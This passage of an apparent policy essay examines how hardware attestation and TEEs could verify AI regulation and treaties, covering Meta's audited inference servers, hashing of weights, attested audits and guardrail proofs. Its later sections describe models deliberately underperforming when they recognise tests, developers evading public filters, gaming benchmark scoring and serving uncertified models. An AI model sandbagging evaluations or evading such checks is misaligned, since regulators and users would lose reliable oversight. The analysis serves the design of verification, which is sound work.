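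*Mind the Gap* describes these endorsements as a measure specifically against physical attacks. It also presents its own protocol, which combines two roots of trust, the chip maker and the data-centre operator. Both schemes suit a regulator who suspects a tenant rather than the operator. If an AI developer rents machines from a large cloud provider, proof that the machines belong to the provider suggests that the developer's staff can't physically attack them. But if the developer owns the data centre, the same proof confirms that the developer has the machines in its possession.

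Platform owners, cloud providers or fleet managers, rather than Intel, sign these statements, and Bronk and colleagues say that a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The draft provides no way to revoke an individual statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. When the owner is being audited, it would be better for an independent body to certify the site, an option that *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) raises for cloud machines.

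### Build on commercial systems and open up the hardware

Gloria Z, who wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes the best case for basing oversight on commercial TEEs despite their known weaknesses. Engineers can reduce most of these weaknesses over years of finding attacks and fixing the flaws they exploit, and commercial demand for private AI services already pays for that work.

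Even with this process, outsiders cannot inspect how a chip maker designs chips, manufactures them and handles the keys. If an auditor were allowed into the factory, everyone else would still have to trust the auditor. Gloria Z proposes open hardware as the answer. Rivals can share encryption algorithms and the Linux kernel because anyone can examine them, and components shared by parties that distrust each other tend to become public in this way.

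OpenTitan and Caliptra are early examples. They publish designs for a root of trust, the small component that holds a device's keys and anchors its measurements. Some open designs have already reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. This makes the idea more than a hope, but there are several gaps between a published design and a trustworthy record:

- The design describes the intended chip, and somebody still has to establish that the factory made that chip. Gloria Z accepts that fabrication and supply chains remain opaque.
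- A root of trust is a tiny part of an AI server. The processor and GPU around it can stay closed.
- An open design does not determine who creates, certifies or keeps copies of the keys.

Gloria Z suggests that physically unclonable functions might help with the keys. These derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so the manufacturer never has to create one. But somebody must still certify that a given key came from a real chip, and a dishonest certifier could also certify a key generated on a laptop. Gloria Z lists vendors' control over keys among the problems without a settled solution, and concedes that a company gains little by making its product robust against a hostile state. Commercial demand may therefore not be enough to make the hardware good enough for a treaty.

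### Do without a shared chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya argues that the search for a chip that two rival states both trust should have very low priority, because nobody can prove that complex electronics contain no hidden flaw. Cankaya cites research in which saboteurs altered a chip during manufacture without adding a gate or changing its layout. This made the change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, and publishing the design would not have exposed it.

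The other evidence comes from nuclear arms control. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a warhead needs an instrument that reports yes or no without revealing the warhead's design. The host must be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

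This is strong evidence against the feasibility of a mutually trusted GPU, which has billions of transistors. It is weaker evidence against a mutually trusted root of trust, because Cankaya's account allows that very simple chips could be mutually trusted. OpenTitan and Caliptra are far simpler than a GPU, but probably not simple enough to qualify.

There is also a tension in Cankaya's position. The paper does not require perfect security, because it assumes that a state which signs an agreement wants to hide any cheating. Such a state is deterred if

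probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

I think the best reason to demand proof for the chip, even if deterrence is enough for the system as a whole, is how the chances of detection combine.

Someone who cheats under many separate checks has to pass every one, so even weak checks add up to a serious risk of being caught. A backdoor in a shared chip avoids most of this risk because its makers can test it in secret on copies of the system, and if it goes undetected once, it will probably go undetected everywhere.

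Cankaya therefore gives each state its own trusted chips and has them check each other's output using network taps and re-executed computations. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres that sends the same light to two receivers.

Using several independent signing keys would apply the same principle to attestation. Suppose an operator has a 5 per cent chance of being able to forge each of two chip makers' signatures. If the chances are independent, the probability that it can forge both is 0.25 per cent. If one government could compel both companies, that probability would stay near 5 per cent.

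Combining an Intel record with an NVIDIA record does not currently provide this protection, because the two keys sign different measurements.

### Make tampering visible

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. How much protection a chip needs depends on who is attacking it, and Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary:

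| Adversary | Likely attacks | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Mostly through software, such as weak secure boot or altered firmware | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced non-state group | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Nation state | Laboratory attacks on individual chips; sabotage of the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find later |

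Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects sites and monitors them remotely. It can't stop a state from diverting uranium, but it can make diversion likely to be detected. Similarly, a state could attack its own chips, and the aim would be to detect the attack through inspections, dissection of sample chips or gaps in a chip registry.

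Ansari sets out the limits of the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so border detectors can't find them. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects, and the system around it took decades to build. Copying a model's weights is much easier than copying fissile material.

Ansari and Cankaya draw opposite lessons from nuclear history partly because they look at different tasks. Counting chips resembles accounting for uranium, for which inspectors have long had workable methods. Signed records are meant for a harder task, finding out what the chips computed without seeing weights or users' data. This is closer to confirming that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

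Ansari's first row also seems too optimistic after 2025, since any company can afford $1,000 of equipment. If a company decides against the scheme, it will be because the scheme requires its staff to cooperate and could lead to prosecution, and a regulator can influence both.

Cankaya relies heavily on seals and guards for tamper evidence, and wants continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the people who enter and the devices they touch, along with random inspections of the equipment. But Cankaya does not expect seals alone to defeat a highly capable adversary in the near future, if ever. Protection also has to begin before the operator takes delivery, because an operator could extract a key before anyone fits the seal, restore the machine and use the key for years.

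### A company cutting costs

Suppose a company runs 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers and wants to replace the approved model with a cheaper one. Its domestic regulator keeps a list of machine identities and rejects duplicates, so the company would need a working key for each server to cover the whole fleet. Many technicians would have to know about the swap, and an inspector could open almost any server and find signs of tampering, if tampering leaves any.

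The penalty does not have to be extreme to deter cheating. If cheating would save the company $10 million and being caught would cost it $200 million, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 5 per cent. The chip maker has no obvious reason to help the company cheat, and a regulator can question employees and demand documents.

Ansari rates TEE attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation, which seems right here. Gloria Z's commercial systems, with seals and unannounced inspections added, are a sensible base. Cankaya's arrangement would be excessive, because a company like this would more likely look for something the measurement leaves out than steal 1,250 keys.

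### A company with its government's help

Suppose the same company wants to hide a project on 13 servers, about 1 per cent of the fleet, and its government approves. The auditor must be an outsider, such as an international body, because the government could overrule its own regulator. Ansari points out that laboratory attacks on thousands of chips are implausible even for a state, but this operator needs only 13 keys.

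If inspectors open 50 of the 1,250 servers at random, they have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of the 13. Four such rounds, each with a new sample, raise that to about 88 per cent. These figures assume that the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it and that the operator has not replaced the servers in the meantime. At 41 per cent, the penalty for being caught would have to be about 2.4 times the expected gain to deter the project, which is hard to achieve if the government sees the gain as a strategic advantage.

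The United States government may also not need to touch any server. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and the government might compel one of them to certify a false key, which would break no seal in the data centre. A company in another country could not get this help so easily and would have to attack its own machines or infiltrate the chip maker.

An auditor could try to match every record to a physical chip, which would expose an invented chip but not a key copied from a real one. Gloria Z argues that relying only on vendors based in the same country is probably unacceptable where national security is at stake, and the argument is persuasive here. Keys from chip makers in different jurisdictions would help, but they would have to be used to sign the same facts, and current products do not offer that.

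### Two rival states

When one rival state inspects another, the inspected state also has reason to fear that a device supplied by the other might leak model weights or military secrets. Each side therefore has reason to reject the other's chips. A signed record addresses neither side's fear, because one side would have to accept a key created by the other side or by a company under its influence.

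Cankaya's argument is stronger on this point, at least for the next few years. Gloria Z agrees that vendor collusion and secret backdoors are in scope for a treaty, and hopes that open hardware will eventually help. Ansari reports an estimate that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months.

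Cankaya's alternative also has drawbacks. It is still a working draft, in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and it requires guards and inspectors inside a rival's data centres, which a government may refuse to allow. When the two sides' chips give different results, someone must also determine whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on how to investigate, but leaves the procedure to be worked out.

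## What the measurement covers and what it leaves out

If the chip reports measurements correctly and the record is fresh, the regulator knows that the machine loaded bytes with certain hashes. This doesn't establish premise 3, that the measurement covers everything that affects the behaviour the rule is about, because bytes that nobody hashed can affect behaviour too. Nor does it establish premise 4, that the measured software does what the rule requires, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does.

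### Taking an inference server apart

When an AMD processor starts a confidential virtual machine, it produces a launch measurement by hashing the memory that holds the machine's initial contents. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes servers that run AI features, such as summaries, on WhatsApp users' messages. On these servers, the launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up settings and the initrd, a small set of files that the kernel uses first.

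The initrd contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it. If an operator alters a program on that file system, the check fails, and if they alter the initrd to skip the check, the launch measurement changes.

Containers (packaged applications), model weights and system prompts load separately, so that Meta can update each without rebuilding the rest. The attestation agent, a program in the main file system, bundles evidence about these items, and the processor signs the bundle's hash alongside the launch measurement. The processor does not check the bundle's contents, so an auditor can rely on them only because the launch measurement indirectly covers the agent.

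The table shows what a launch measurement normally includes on a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, though designs vary.

| Part of the server | In the launch measurement? | How else a record can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The virtual machine's: yes. The processor's own: no | The processor reports its own firmware version |
| Kernel | Often | On some clouds, a virtual TPM measures it |
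| Serving program | Only indirectly | Measured software checks its hash before running it |
| Configuration flags | Kernel start-up settings: often. Settings that the host supplies later: often not | Measured software hashes them or restricts their values |
| GPU firmware | No | The GPU's own signed record, if something checks it |
| Model weights | No | Measured software hashes them as they load |
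| System prompt | Only if the developer builds it into the image | Measured software hashes it as it loads |
| Safety filter | Its code, if it is in the image; its model and thresholds often not | Separate hashes, or a separate record if it runs on another machine |
| External tools | No | At most, the record covers the code that calls them |

An auditor should ask about each part separately, as the safety filter shows. Meta logs the thresholds for its integrity checks and the program that applies them as separate items. If a filter blocked any answer with a risk score above 0.8 and someone raised the threshold to 0.999, it would block almost nothing, but the hash of its code would stay the same.

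External tools are harder to cover. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a software agent in a TEE and confirms that it is exactly the right program. The agent sends its prompts over the internet to a commercial AI model, which runs outside the TEE. The record is accurate, but it does not identify that model. An auditor would also have to read an approved serving program's code to find out whether it could forward some requests to another server.

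### What an audit of WhatsApp's servers found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its system before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to deployed machines. They treated Meta's own staff as possible attackers, which makes the audit unusually relevant to a regulator who suspects the operator. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Three of those eight were gaps in what the measurement record covered.

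One gap was a configuration file that the virtual machine read from the host but that no measurement included. An engineer with access to the host could use the file to make the machine run malicious code, and the signed record would still match the approved version. Meta still doesn't measure the file, but now accepts only a fixed set of settings from it, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols. These limits may be enough to protect users' messages, but someone auditing the model's behaviour would also want to know whether any permitted setting changes that behaviour.

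The host also supplied tables describing the virtual machine's hardware. A malicious host could add a fake device to these tables and use it to reach protected memory, again without changing the launch measurement. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now includes that hash.

The third gap was that Meta's virtual machines switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked the GPU's signed record, so a device imitating a GPU could have copied the data passing through it. The virtual machines now check the record before starting the main service.

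The consultants also found that when they altered a file so that it no longer matched its published hash, the checking program reported an error but the main service started anyway. Meta has since changed this so that the service does not start if the check fails.

An auditor with only the signed records would have seen a pass in each of these cases. The consultants found the problems by reading the code and feeding the machines bad inputs.

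Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes the problems to the way Meta built its system, not to TEEs themselves, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. One audit is weak evidence about the industry, but Meta has large security teams and had strong reasons to get this right, so a regulator should probably expect similar gaps in any system that nobody has examined as closely.

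### A request served a week after start-up

Suppose a server has only the usual start-up check that NVIDIA describes. It passes the check on 5 October and answers a harmful request on 12 October. The regulator has a record of what the server loaded on the 5th. To apply that record to the 12th, the regulator has to assume that the server did not restart with other software, that the approved software allowed no relevant changes, and that nobody broke into the server.

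If the processor produced a second record on the 12th, it would sign the same launch measurement again. This would show that a virtual machine launched from the approved image was running on that date, but not that the contents of its memory were still as the developer intended. Gloria Z points out that someone who compromised the running kernel could replace programs, shared libraries or configuration files after launch.

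One response is to prevent changes after launch, so that the launch measurement stays informative. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview from 2024, describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. They run only code from a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can change the list while a server is running. The servers also have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and run commands.

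Another response is to have measured software check whatever loads next. Tinfoil, one of the private AI services that Gloria Z examined, includes a small boot program and the hash of a configuration file in the launch measurement. The boot program runs first, enforces the configuration, checks the GPUs and adds the results to the report that the processor signs. Meta's attestation agent works similarly and produces new evidence for each connection. Linux can go further with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as programs open them and extends a TPM register with each hash.

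These methods record files when they load. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can change what it does in memory without loading any new file, so no new hash appears. An attacker who takes over the recording software can also make it produce false records. When Hess and colleagues reviewed Meta's plan to run applications in containers, they warned that a malicious application that escaped from its container could generate records with false container measurements.

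Regular restarts limit how long such an attack can last, because an attacker would have to break in again after each one. Meta says it restarts all its confidential virtual machines regularly and gives their base images expiry dates a few weeks away.

The value of the 5 October record as evidence a week later therefore depends mostly on the software it identifies. If that software resembles Apple's, the record is good evidence about 12 October unless someone knew of an unpatched flaw. If it is an ordinary Linux system on which administrators can log in and install programs, the record provides almost no evidence about 12 October, even though its hashes are correct.

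### Identifying a model by its hash

By comparing hashes, an auditor can check whether the operator's machine loaded the same weights file that an outside body tested. If the hashes differ, the auditor cannot tell from them whether one weight changed trivially or the whole model was replaced.

Developers often quantise a model before serving it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantised file will not match the hash of the file that was tested.

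The operator could instead hash the original file and quantise it afterwards, but then the record would identify only the original file. Take a model with two weights, 0.37 and 0.82. Rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 and 0.8, while cutting off the last digit gives 0.3 and 0.8. The original file has the same hash in both cases, but the served models differ. The auditor would therefore also need a measurement of the conversion program and its settings. It would be simpler for the testing body to test the quantised version and approve its hash, though it would have to repeat this for every version the developer wants to serve.

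A loosely specified hash has the opposite problem, that different models can match it. Gloria Z warns that a developer might leave out how the numbers are arranged to hide the model's architecture. Suppose a scheme hashes the numbers 1 to 6 in order but does not record the shape of the table they belong to. A table of two rows and three columns then has the same hash as one of three rows and two columns, although a model would use them differently.

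Hess and colleagues found a real example in Meta's system. Meta hashed each file in a package, put the hashes in alphabetical order of file name and hashed the result. The file names themselves were not part of the hash. A package could therefore contain the tested model and a second, apparently unused file, and an operator could swap their roles by renaming them:

| Position in the hash | Approved package | Renamed package |
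|---|---|---|
| 1 | "model" contains the tested weights | "archive" contains the tested weights |
| 2 | "unused" contains other weights | "model" contains other weights |

Both packages have the same hash, but the server loads different weights from each. The consultants recommended hashing a single archive file that preserves names and folders. Their summary lists the problem as resolved, but their detailed review of Meta's fixes lists it as unresolved. The detailed review is probably right, because it includes Meta's explanation that internal controls limit the risk while the company considers longer-term solutions.

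The hash also has to cover everything that modifies the model. Developers can modify a model without changing its weights by loading a small file of adjustments, called an adapter, on top of them. A weights file may also contain more than numbers. At the time of the audit, Meta used a file format that can carry executable code, but it has since moved to software that does not load that format.

Meta publishes hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps the contents private. An outsider can therefore see that a system prompt changed, but not whether the new one contains instructions to be more careful or less careful. To find out, a regulator would need the right to read the prompt.

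Another approach is to control where a known model can run. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard under which a machine gets the key to decrypt a model's weights only if its signed records meet the model builder's conditions.

OPAQUE says it ran the key release on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration runs in one ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the reference code follows its own rules, but a builder would have to test the hardware separately. Even on real hardware, the scheme restricts where one set of weights can be decrypted but does not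 stop the operator from serving a different model.

### From a hash to source code

An auditor who wants to know what a measured program does will usually want its source code, the text that programmers write. The measurement covers the binary that the machine loads, which a compiler produces from the source code. If the operator hands over the source code, the auditor still has to confirm that the measured binary was compiled from it.

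With a reproducible build, the auditor can do this directly:

1. Obtain the source code, the build instructions and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries.
2. Build the program on a separate machine.
3. Hash the result and compare it with the measurement in the signed record.

A match means that the auditor is reading the source of the program that the machine loaded. Ordinary builds often fail to match even when nobody has tampered with the code. For example, if the compiler writes the build time into the binary, two builds a minute apart will have different hashes.

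Instead of repeating the build, auditors commonly rely on a trusted builder, an outside service such as GitHub Actions that compiles the program and signs a statement linking the binary's hash to a version of the source code. The auditor then has to trust the service, which is reasonable if it is independent of the operator. If the operator runs the build system, the auditor is relying on the operator's account of its own software.

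Hess and colleagues rated the lack of reproducible builds at Meta as a high-severity problem. Staff compiled the bootloader by hand and stored it internally, where one engineer could replace it. Hess and colleagues gave the example of a bootloader that compared only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker could find a matching malicious file by trial and error. The bootloader would behave normally in tests, and its hash would go into the public log as an approved version.

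Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks the origin of each component. The consultants consider this problem only partly resolved because outsiders still can't rebuild the complete image.

Apple relies more on publishing binaries. It promises to publish the measurements of all code that runs on Private Cloud Compute in a tamper-evident log, and to release the matching software images within 90 days. A user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download these images and run them in a virtual machine on their own computers.

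Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers have to examine much of the system as a binary, which is slower and makes flaws easier to miss. Under the 90-day limit, a release could handle requests for almost three months before any outsider saw it. Still, an operator that publishes every image cannot later deny what it ran, and a regulator could ask for this publication without waiting for reproducible builds.

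In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). According to InfoQ (2026), evidence about any component there that could leak user data depends on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one would not defeat the check. This goes further than the usual pairing of a processor's record with a GPU's, but the vendors InfoQ names (Intel, NVIDIA and Google) are all American, so one government might still be able to compel them all.

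### Known software, unknown behaviour

Even with a complete measurement and a reproducible build, the auditor learns only which program ran. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the things its system does not protect against. A safety filter with a bug still has a stable hash, so a matching hash does not show that the filter works. Gloria Z adds that a program can be present in the measured image without running, so an auditor has to check that requests actually pass through the filter.

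In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued that a hash identifies a program but doesn't show how it will behave, which is what the remote party wants to know. They proposed attesting a trusted language runtime, the software that runs programs written in a language such as Java. The runtime could then inspect a program's code, monitor it as it ran and report whether it had the required properties.

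In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out that exact hashes stop matching after every update and reveal more about a machine than the other party needs. They also feared that companies would use hashes to shut out competitors' software. They proposed that a machine instead prove that it has a certain property, such as keeping programs isolated from each other. A trusted third party could certify which configurations have that property.

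The runtime approach suits rules about the software around a model, such as "every answer passes through the filter before it leaves the server." Analysis of the possible paths through a program can sometimes establish that such a rule holds. Whether the model refuses to help make a biological weapon, however, depends on billions of weights, and no known analysis can reliably determine this from them.

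For a rule of that kind, third-party certification is the more realistic option. The certifier would state that a model with a given hash meets the rule, and the auditor would check that the server loaded that model. But the certifier could run only a finite number of tests, and the certificate would be no more reliable than those tests, even if a chip had signed the results.

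## Signed claims about a model's tests, training and safeguards

A regulator that relies on a test result also needs to know that the test took place. A developer could report a false score, leave out the questions its model got wrong or test a different model. To rule these out, researchers run the test inside a TEE, and the chip signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. The same method can show how a developer trained a model, or that a safety filter checked an answer.

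Such records are closer to what regulators care about than a list of loaded files. They still depend on premise 4, because a program that reported a score of 95 per cent without testing the model would also get a valid signature. Someone therefore has to read the testing program and approve its hash.

### An audit inside a TEE

A developer usually doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions in advance. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a procedure that keeps both secret:

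1. If the model is too large for the TEE, a first TEE quantises it and signs the hashes of the original and the smaller version. This gives an auditor the link between the two files that comparing hashes cannot provide.
2. A fresh TEE starts from published software and generates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a record of the TEE's measurements and its public key, and the developer and the auditor each check that record.
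3. The developer encrypts the model so that only this TEE can decrypt it. The auditor does the same with the test code and the questions, which it has agreed with the regulator.
4. The TEE runs the test and produces one overall score. It publishes the score in a tamper-evident log, along with a signed record that links it to the hashes of the model, code and questions.
5. When customers use the model, another TEE loads it and shuts down if the hash differs from the logged one. For each answer, the chip signs a record that links the model, its score, the prompt and the answer.

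The pseudocode for step 4 leaves the score out of the signed data, although Schnabl and colleagues write that the record binds the score to the model. This is probably a mistake, but a system built as printed would let an operator attach any score to a genuine record, so an auditor should check which fields a signature covers.

The prototype ran the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, quantised to 4 bits per weight, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The model correctly answered 51.4 per cent of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and gave toxic replies to 2.4 per cent of the prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to chatbots. The third benchmark tested how well it summarised documents.

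These results show that the procedure works. They are weaker evidence about safety audits, because two of the three benchmarks measure general ability and none tests for a dangerous capability such as helping to make weapons.

### Records of data, training and single answers

Many developers publish a model card, a short document about how they trained a model and how well it performs. Readers have to take the developer's word for it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, back up these claims with signed records from four programs, each in its own TEE:

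- The dataset program reads the training data and reports a property of it, such as the proportion of women.
- The training program trains a model and signs the hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model.
- The metric program tests a model and signs its score together with the hashes of the model and the test data.
- The inference program runs a model and signs the hashes of the model, the input and the output.

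Matching hashes link the records. One of the models that Duddu and colleagues trained uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Linked records could show that this model made a particular prediction, that the model was right 81 per cent of the time on a certain test set, and what proportion of the people in its training data were women.

The verifier also needs a list of which program may make which claim. Without one, an operator could write its own program to sign a false accuracy figure. In the prototype, Duddu and colleagues wrote this list into the verifier's code. They rely on outside experts to answer questions that no program can, such as whether a test set suits its purpose, and these experts can sign their own certificates.

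The prototype used Intel's SGX and very small models, the largest with 14.7 million weights. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers extended the design to language models on a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. Large sets of training data do not fit in the TEE's memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. The new design had to address the risk that the operator could change those records between reads.

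The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it. A chain of hashes like the one in a TPM would give a different result for every order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead:

combined hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × h(record 3) × … (modulo a large prime)

In a toy version with 97 as the prime, three records have hashes 3, 5 and 7. These multiply to 105 in any order, and dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 8. If the operator changes the second record and its hash becomes 6, the product is 126 and the remainder is 29. The real program also joins each record to its position number before hashing it, so the combined hash is wrong if the program requests record 17 and the disk supplies record 42.

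Chantasantitam and colleagues tested and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights, but the only model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, which has 124 million. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, so a signed record of that training is still a long way off.

### Showing that a filter checked an answer

People increasingly talk to AI agents that strangers run, for example through a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The stranger may claim that a safety filter checks every answer, but the user cannot see whether it does. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, offer a way to check:

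1. The developer starts a public program containing the filter inside a TEE, and the TEE measures it.
2. The program loads the developer's agent, which stays private, and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter.
3. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement along with a hash of the user's message and the answer.
4. The user compares the measurement with that of the public code, and the hash with the conversation.

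Step 3 is a form of output binding. The program may also leave the user's message out of the hash. The record then shows that the filter checked the answer, but not which question the agent was answering.

Jin and colleagues built this on Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an agent that can use tools and reply to messages on its owner's behalf. They tried to defeat the check by changing a line of the filter's code (10 attempts), a byte of the signed record (100 attempts) and the answer shown to the user (100 attempts). The check detected every attempt, as it should if the cryptography works.

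One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, is itself a language model, and the prototype called it over the internet instead of running it in the TEE. The signed record therefore covers only the code that calls the filter, as it would with any external model. Jin and colleagues say this code can check that it has reached the genuine service, but they leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

Another weakness is that the unmeasured agent runs alongside the filter. If the agent could run commands inside the TEE, it might be able to bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text instructions, which the TEE never executes as code. That seems sensible, but it would exclude agents that need their own software.

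### Certificates for everything a data centre runs

The designs so far cover computations that a developer chooses to run in a special program. States verifying an AI treaty would also need records of ordinary work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), discusses "workload certificates", which AI chips would sign to confirm how they produced their results. A certificate could confirm that a model came from particular code and data, or that an output came from a particular model and input.

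A limited version already exists as open-source software. The full version, which Baker and colleagues only outline, would work roughly like this:

1. When the developer loads a job, it declares whether the job trains a model or runs one, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The chips' system software, which the developer cannot replace unnoticed, checks this declaration against the code and the movement of data.
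3. The system software runs any required safety tests, or records enough data for someone to run them later.
4. The chip signs a certificate of the result.

Step 2 is the hard part because a developer could declare a harmless model and disguise the real weights as something else. The software therefore can't assume that the final output of training is the model. It could look for patterns typical of training, such as chips pooling their results. Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised weights and data as an open research problem.

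They also describe how a developer could defeat a naive check by writing a "training" program that does no training and instead copies finished weights hidden in its "training data". A certificate would correctly identify the code, the data and the resulting model, and rerunning the program would produce the same weights. Only examining the code or data would reveal the trick.

Laminator makes this trick much harder, because the TEE measures the training program and the developer supplies only data and settings. However, somebody has to approve each version of that program. This is manageable for a standard training script but probably much less so for a company that changes its training code every week.

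Someone also has to notice if a certificate is missing. Baker and colleagues suggest, among other things, that chips keep a protected count of the certificates they have signed.

### A sound run of a poor benchmark

Suppose a rule bans the release of any model that scores above 55 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a signed record shows a score of 51.4 per cent. The record confirms that a model with a specific hash got this score when a specific program tested it on a specific set of questions, but not that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

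The MMLU results from Schnabl and colleagues show how much a score depends on the testing program. In the score of 51.4 per cent, answers that the program could not read count as wrong. Leaving those answers out raises the score to 57.4 per cent. Both figures are accurate for the same run, but only the lower one is below the limit. A developer that wanted a low score could train its model to answer in a format that the program can't read.

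Chance also affects test scores. With 500 questions, a score of 51.4 per cent has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Schnabl and colleagues also ran the quantised model twice outside the TEE, where it scored 52.6 and 48.6 per cent, and they attribute the small differences to randomness in how it generates text. A developer could exploit this by repeating the test and submitting only the best result. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time, five attempts give it a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. Each attempt would produce a genuine record, so a regulator should either start the test itself or insist on seeing every run.

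A developer can also train a model on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret prevents this for new tests but not for public ones such as MMLU. Laminator might help, because Duddu and colleagues say it can attest any property expressible in Python. A program running inside a TEE could search the training data for the test questions and sign the result. It would find exact copies easily but could miss paraphrases.

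Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about a benchmark score may not capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. They treat choosing the rule as a separate problem from verifying compliance with it.

### A model that recognises the test

Some models can deliberately underperform on a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention this as a problem with current audits, but nothing in their procedure prevents it. Their records would still confirm which answers the model gave in the test and, through the hash, that customers are using the same weights. But the same weights can respond differently to different prompts, so the records do not confirm that the model responds to customers as it did to the auditor. Laminator's metric records and the test results in a workload certificate have the same limitation.

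Test prompts can be easy to recognise. In the MMLU test, each prompt ended with an instruction in capital letters to answer with A, B, C or D only, which few customers would write. An auditor could use prompts that look like ordinary requests and keep them secret so that the developer cannot train the model to spot them. Such prompts are harder to recognise, but a capable model might still find clues that the auditor overlooked.

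If the audited model gives a customer a harmful answer, the signed record from step 5 of the audit procedure ties that answer to the model, so the developer could not claim that the customer made it up or that another model produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the customer could show the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit fell short. This may expose a model that behaved well only during the test, though by then it would already have done some harm.

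### A filter that runs but misses the harm

In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in ToxicChat. At that rate, about 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would get through, each with a valid record. The record confirms that the filter program processed the answer before the user saw it, not that the answer is harmless.

The 54 per cent figure comes from ordinary test data, and a dishonest developer could do far more damage. The filter has to be public for users to check its measurement, so the developer can try different wordings on a private copy until one gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets around its filter and misleads users with false advice while still presenting valid records. They warn that these records "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

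They recommend that users insist on filters that researchers have tested widely. This would help against careless developers, but less against dishonest ones. Dishonest developers can practise against a good filter too, although finding wording that gets past it should take them longer.

Using a language model as the auditor raises a similar difficulty. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source model inside a TEE to repeatedly check an AI company's internal practices. A signed record could confirm which model made the judgement and what the company had allowed it to look for, but the judgement could still be wrong. The proposal raises the question of what should happen then.

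### A certified model that customers never use

If a developer has one model audited and serves another, the audit record still confirms the first model's score, but it does not identify the model customers use. Neither does a metric record from Laminator or a workload certificate for a safety test.

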